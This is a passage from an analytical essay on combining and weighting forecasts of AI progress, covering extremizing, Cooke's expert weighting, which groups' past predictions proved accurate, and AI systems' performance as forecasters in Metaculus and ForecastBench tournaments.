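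In the last row, the experts alone have a typical error of 10, so a plain average with the public is worse than ignoring the public. It therefore makes sense to drop clearly bad sources and weight the rest equally. Metaculus found this pattern in an early 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots. It scored the bots against a team of ten professional forecasters, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The top bot alone scored −4.5. Unweighted teams of the best two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament, the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

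Combining medians also hides uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If each source contributes a variance of 100, a typical expert's distribution has a standard deviation of 10 points, but the average of all the distributions has a standard deviation of about 14 points. A reader who pairs the median forecast with a typical expert's range will therefore see outcomes fall outside that range more often than expected.

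### Extremizing and performance weights

Averaging probabilities can make a group's forecast too cautious. Suppose three forecasters all start at 50%, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Someone who had seen all three pieces would add the changes in log odds, 3 × 0.847 = 2.54, and say 93%, but the average is still 70%. Extremizing corrects this by multiplying the log odds of the average by a number greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%.

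If the three forecasters had all seen the same evidence, 70% would be right and extremizing would make the group overconfident. AI forecasters read many of the same papers and try the same models, so the extremizing multiplier should probably be close to 1.

Extremizing can push a forecast the wrong way. Suppose the three forecasters had started at 10%, a more realistic figure for a dramatic AI milestone, and each had separate evidence that justified moving to 20%. Combining the evidence gives 56%. Doubling the log odds of the average gives 6%, because it takes 50% as everyone's starting point. A better method measures how far the group has moved from its actual starting point, but someone has to decide what that was.

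The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts by testing them. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for "seed" questions, whose answers the researcher knows or will soon know. For a well-calibrated expert, about one answer in ten should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow. Experts who score below a cutoff get no weight.

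Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions.

| Outcomes | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 5 | 3 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95th | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of a mismatch at least this large if the expert is well calibrated | 0.68 | 0.008 |

If their ranges are equally narrow, expert A gets about 80 times as much weight as expert B, so expert B has almost no effect on the result.

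That verdict is harsh if the questions aren't independent. Ten seed questions about AI benchmarks might all depend on one strong new model, which may be the only thing expert B misjudged. An expert who always expects fast progress would easily pass the same test. Seed questions for AI would therefore need to cover several years and kinds of progress. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which could supply such questions.

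### Which group has been most accurate?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd rates the *AI 2027* scenario as one of the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

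Other records support only part of this ranking. In the XPT, experts did better than superforecasters on AI but not over all subjects, and the Forecasting Research Institute found both groups clearly better than educated members of the public. In LEAP, the order has sometimes reversed. For example, superforecasters expected faster growth in the time horizon than experts did. The 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters may have closed since, so it is a poor reason to give superforecasters less weight now.

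Company leaders look much worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger. By September, five of its 11 predictions had settled and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four misses include predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. It also counts a prediction as a miss if it comes true three months late.

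In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, about 20 months away. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, 16 months away. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk simply moved the date back. But Todd's rule would stretch the original 20 months to between 20 and 60, so the first prediction could still come true as late as April 2029. A range that wide makes the rule hard to prove wrong.

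Company leaders also choose what to predict, unlike a fixed panel whose members all answer the same questions. Journalists choose which predictions to repeat, and optimism helps the leaders raise money. A reader can still use their dates as the early end of a range. To get a single number, a reader could multiply the stated wait by about 1.7, the geometric midpoint of Todd's range, which would turn 12 months into about 20. That multiplier comes from one 18-month period of unusually fast AI progress, so the right multiplier is probably somewhat larger.

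### From two years to twenty

All of these records cover a few years at most, but many readers want forecasts that look decades ahead. If the correlation between accuracy over two years and accuracy over twenty were 0.2, a group one standard deviation better than average in the short run would be, on average, only 0.2 standard deviations better in the long run. Weights based on short-run records should then be close to equal. Nobody knows the real correlation, and Sarma and colleagues call the use of track records for long-range questions an open problem.

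The limited evidence on weighting and correcting forecasts isn't encouraging. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, so weighting respondents by their benchmark accuracy would hardly have changed the group's HLMI date. AI has progressed faster than forecast on several benchmarks, but a correction based on those errors may not improve other forecasts. When Levermore divided the waiting times for the 2016 survey's near-term milestones by 1.5, the forecasts got worse. The same division would move the 2023 ESPAI date for HLMI from 2047 to 2039.

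*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that expecting change to be slower than it seems is a good habit for questions about the next few months, but may be a bad one for the next few decades. Long-range forecasters also get no quick feedback to teach them to drop it. This could be one reason superforecasters underestimated AI progress so much in their 2022 forecasts, since they earned their reputation on shorter-term questions.

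A good forecasting record may not carry over to other subjects, either. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people forecast AI well by taking steep trend lines seriously, which doesn't help with politics, culture or relations between countries. Nardo's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning, then AI agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. It also predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, and neither happened as described. *AI 2027* was also wrong about politics when it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

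If Nardo is right, the problem will grow, because politics will increasingly determine how AI develops. No trend line shows how voters will react to job losses or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

The argument rests on two documents, largely by the same person, and Nardo sorted their claims after seeing which had come true. Political forecasts may also be harder for everyone, in which case Kokotajlo's could still be better than other people's. A fair test would compare several forecasters on the same political questions. The line between technology and everything else is also blurry. AI revenue is an economic quantity, and forecasters missed it mainly because they put too little trust in its steep trend. Still, a reader who wants to know about public opinion or regulation should look for people with a record on those subjects, because accuracy on benchmarks is weak evidence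 of accuracy on either.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, at least on short-range questions about many subjects. Since 2024, Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of its best bots with a team of ten professionals. Wilson reports the bots' scores, where zero again means equal accuracy.

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
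| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals still won both 2026 rounds, but by margins that could easily be luck. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in summer only four did. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by more. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. (He has worked with a company that makes one of them.)

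The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. ForecastBench, the institute's own test, mixes questions generated from data series with questions from prediction platforms. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on it. But the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. It planned to collect new answers in autumn 2026.

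Some critics doubt that the AI systems are forecasting independently of the markets. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts the model was given. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market price they received for each question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters didn't beat it either. If an AI system mostly repeats the market price, averaging its forecast with that price changes almost nothing, however accurate the system looks.

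AI systems also make similar mistakes to one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters whose errors have that correlation makes the typical error only 8% smaller, compared with 32% at a correlation of 0.2, which Spiro says is typical of people. Part of the 0.77 comes from the outcomes, since two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors. The models were also older, and Spiro gave them only the question and some background. But builders seem to take the problem seriously. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament included xAI's Grok partly because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models.

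These tests cover many subjects, and success on them may not extend to AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly because both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. One such miss could be bad luck, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think the forecasts have a problem. But the bots may have learned the human habit of expecting little change. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

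The closest thing to a large test on AI questions covers the results of experiments rather than milestones. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how much each of 269 proposed changes would raise or lower a machine-learning program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results (*R*² = 0.49).

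Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to the predictions as a function of the results. Its slope was 0.61 for Opus 5.5 and lower for the others, so they concluded that every model underestimates large changes. But a rational forecaster's predictions vary less than the outcomes, as Muth pointed out, so this slope should be below 1. For a rational forecaster it would equal *R*², which is 0.49 here. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope, which runs from predictions to results, is *R*² divided by the slope they report:

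0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.8.

The models' predictions were therefore too spread out for the information behind them, even though they were smaller than the biggest results. When Opus 5.5 predicts a 10-point gain, a reader should expect about 8. For Kimi K3, the least accurate of the five, the slope is about 0.6, so a reader should expect about 6.

People already use AI models to answer forecasting questions that nobody can score for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the unweighted median of four leading models' forecasts. In September, the median was a 6% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with the four models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. LEAP's experts had given 2% on a similar question. Equal weights are sensible here because there is no track record to justify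 others, but four models with strongly correlated errors provide little more information than one.

The same dashboard includes a forecast that researchers can check much sooner. The models' forecast for the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, is 176 on March 10, 2027.
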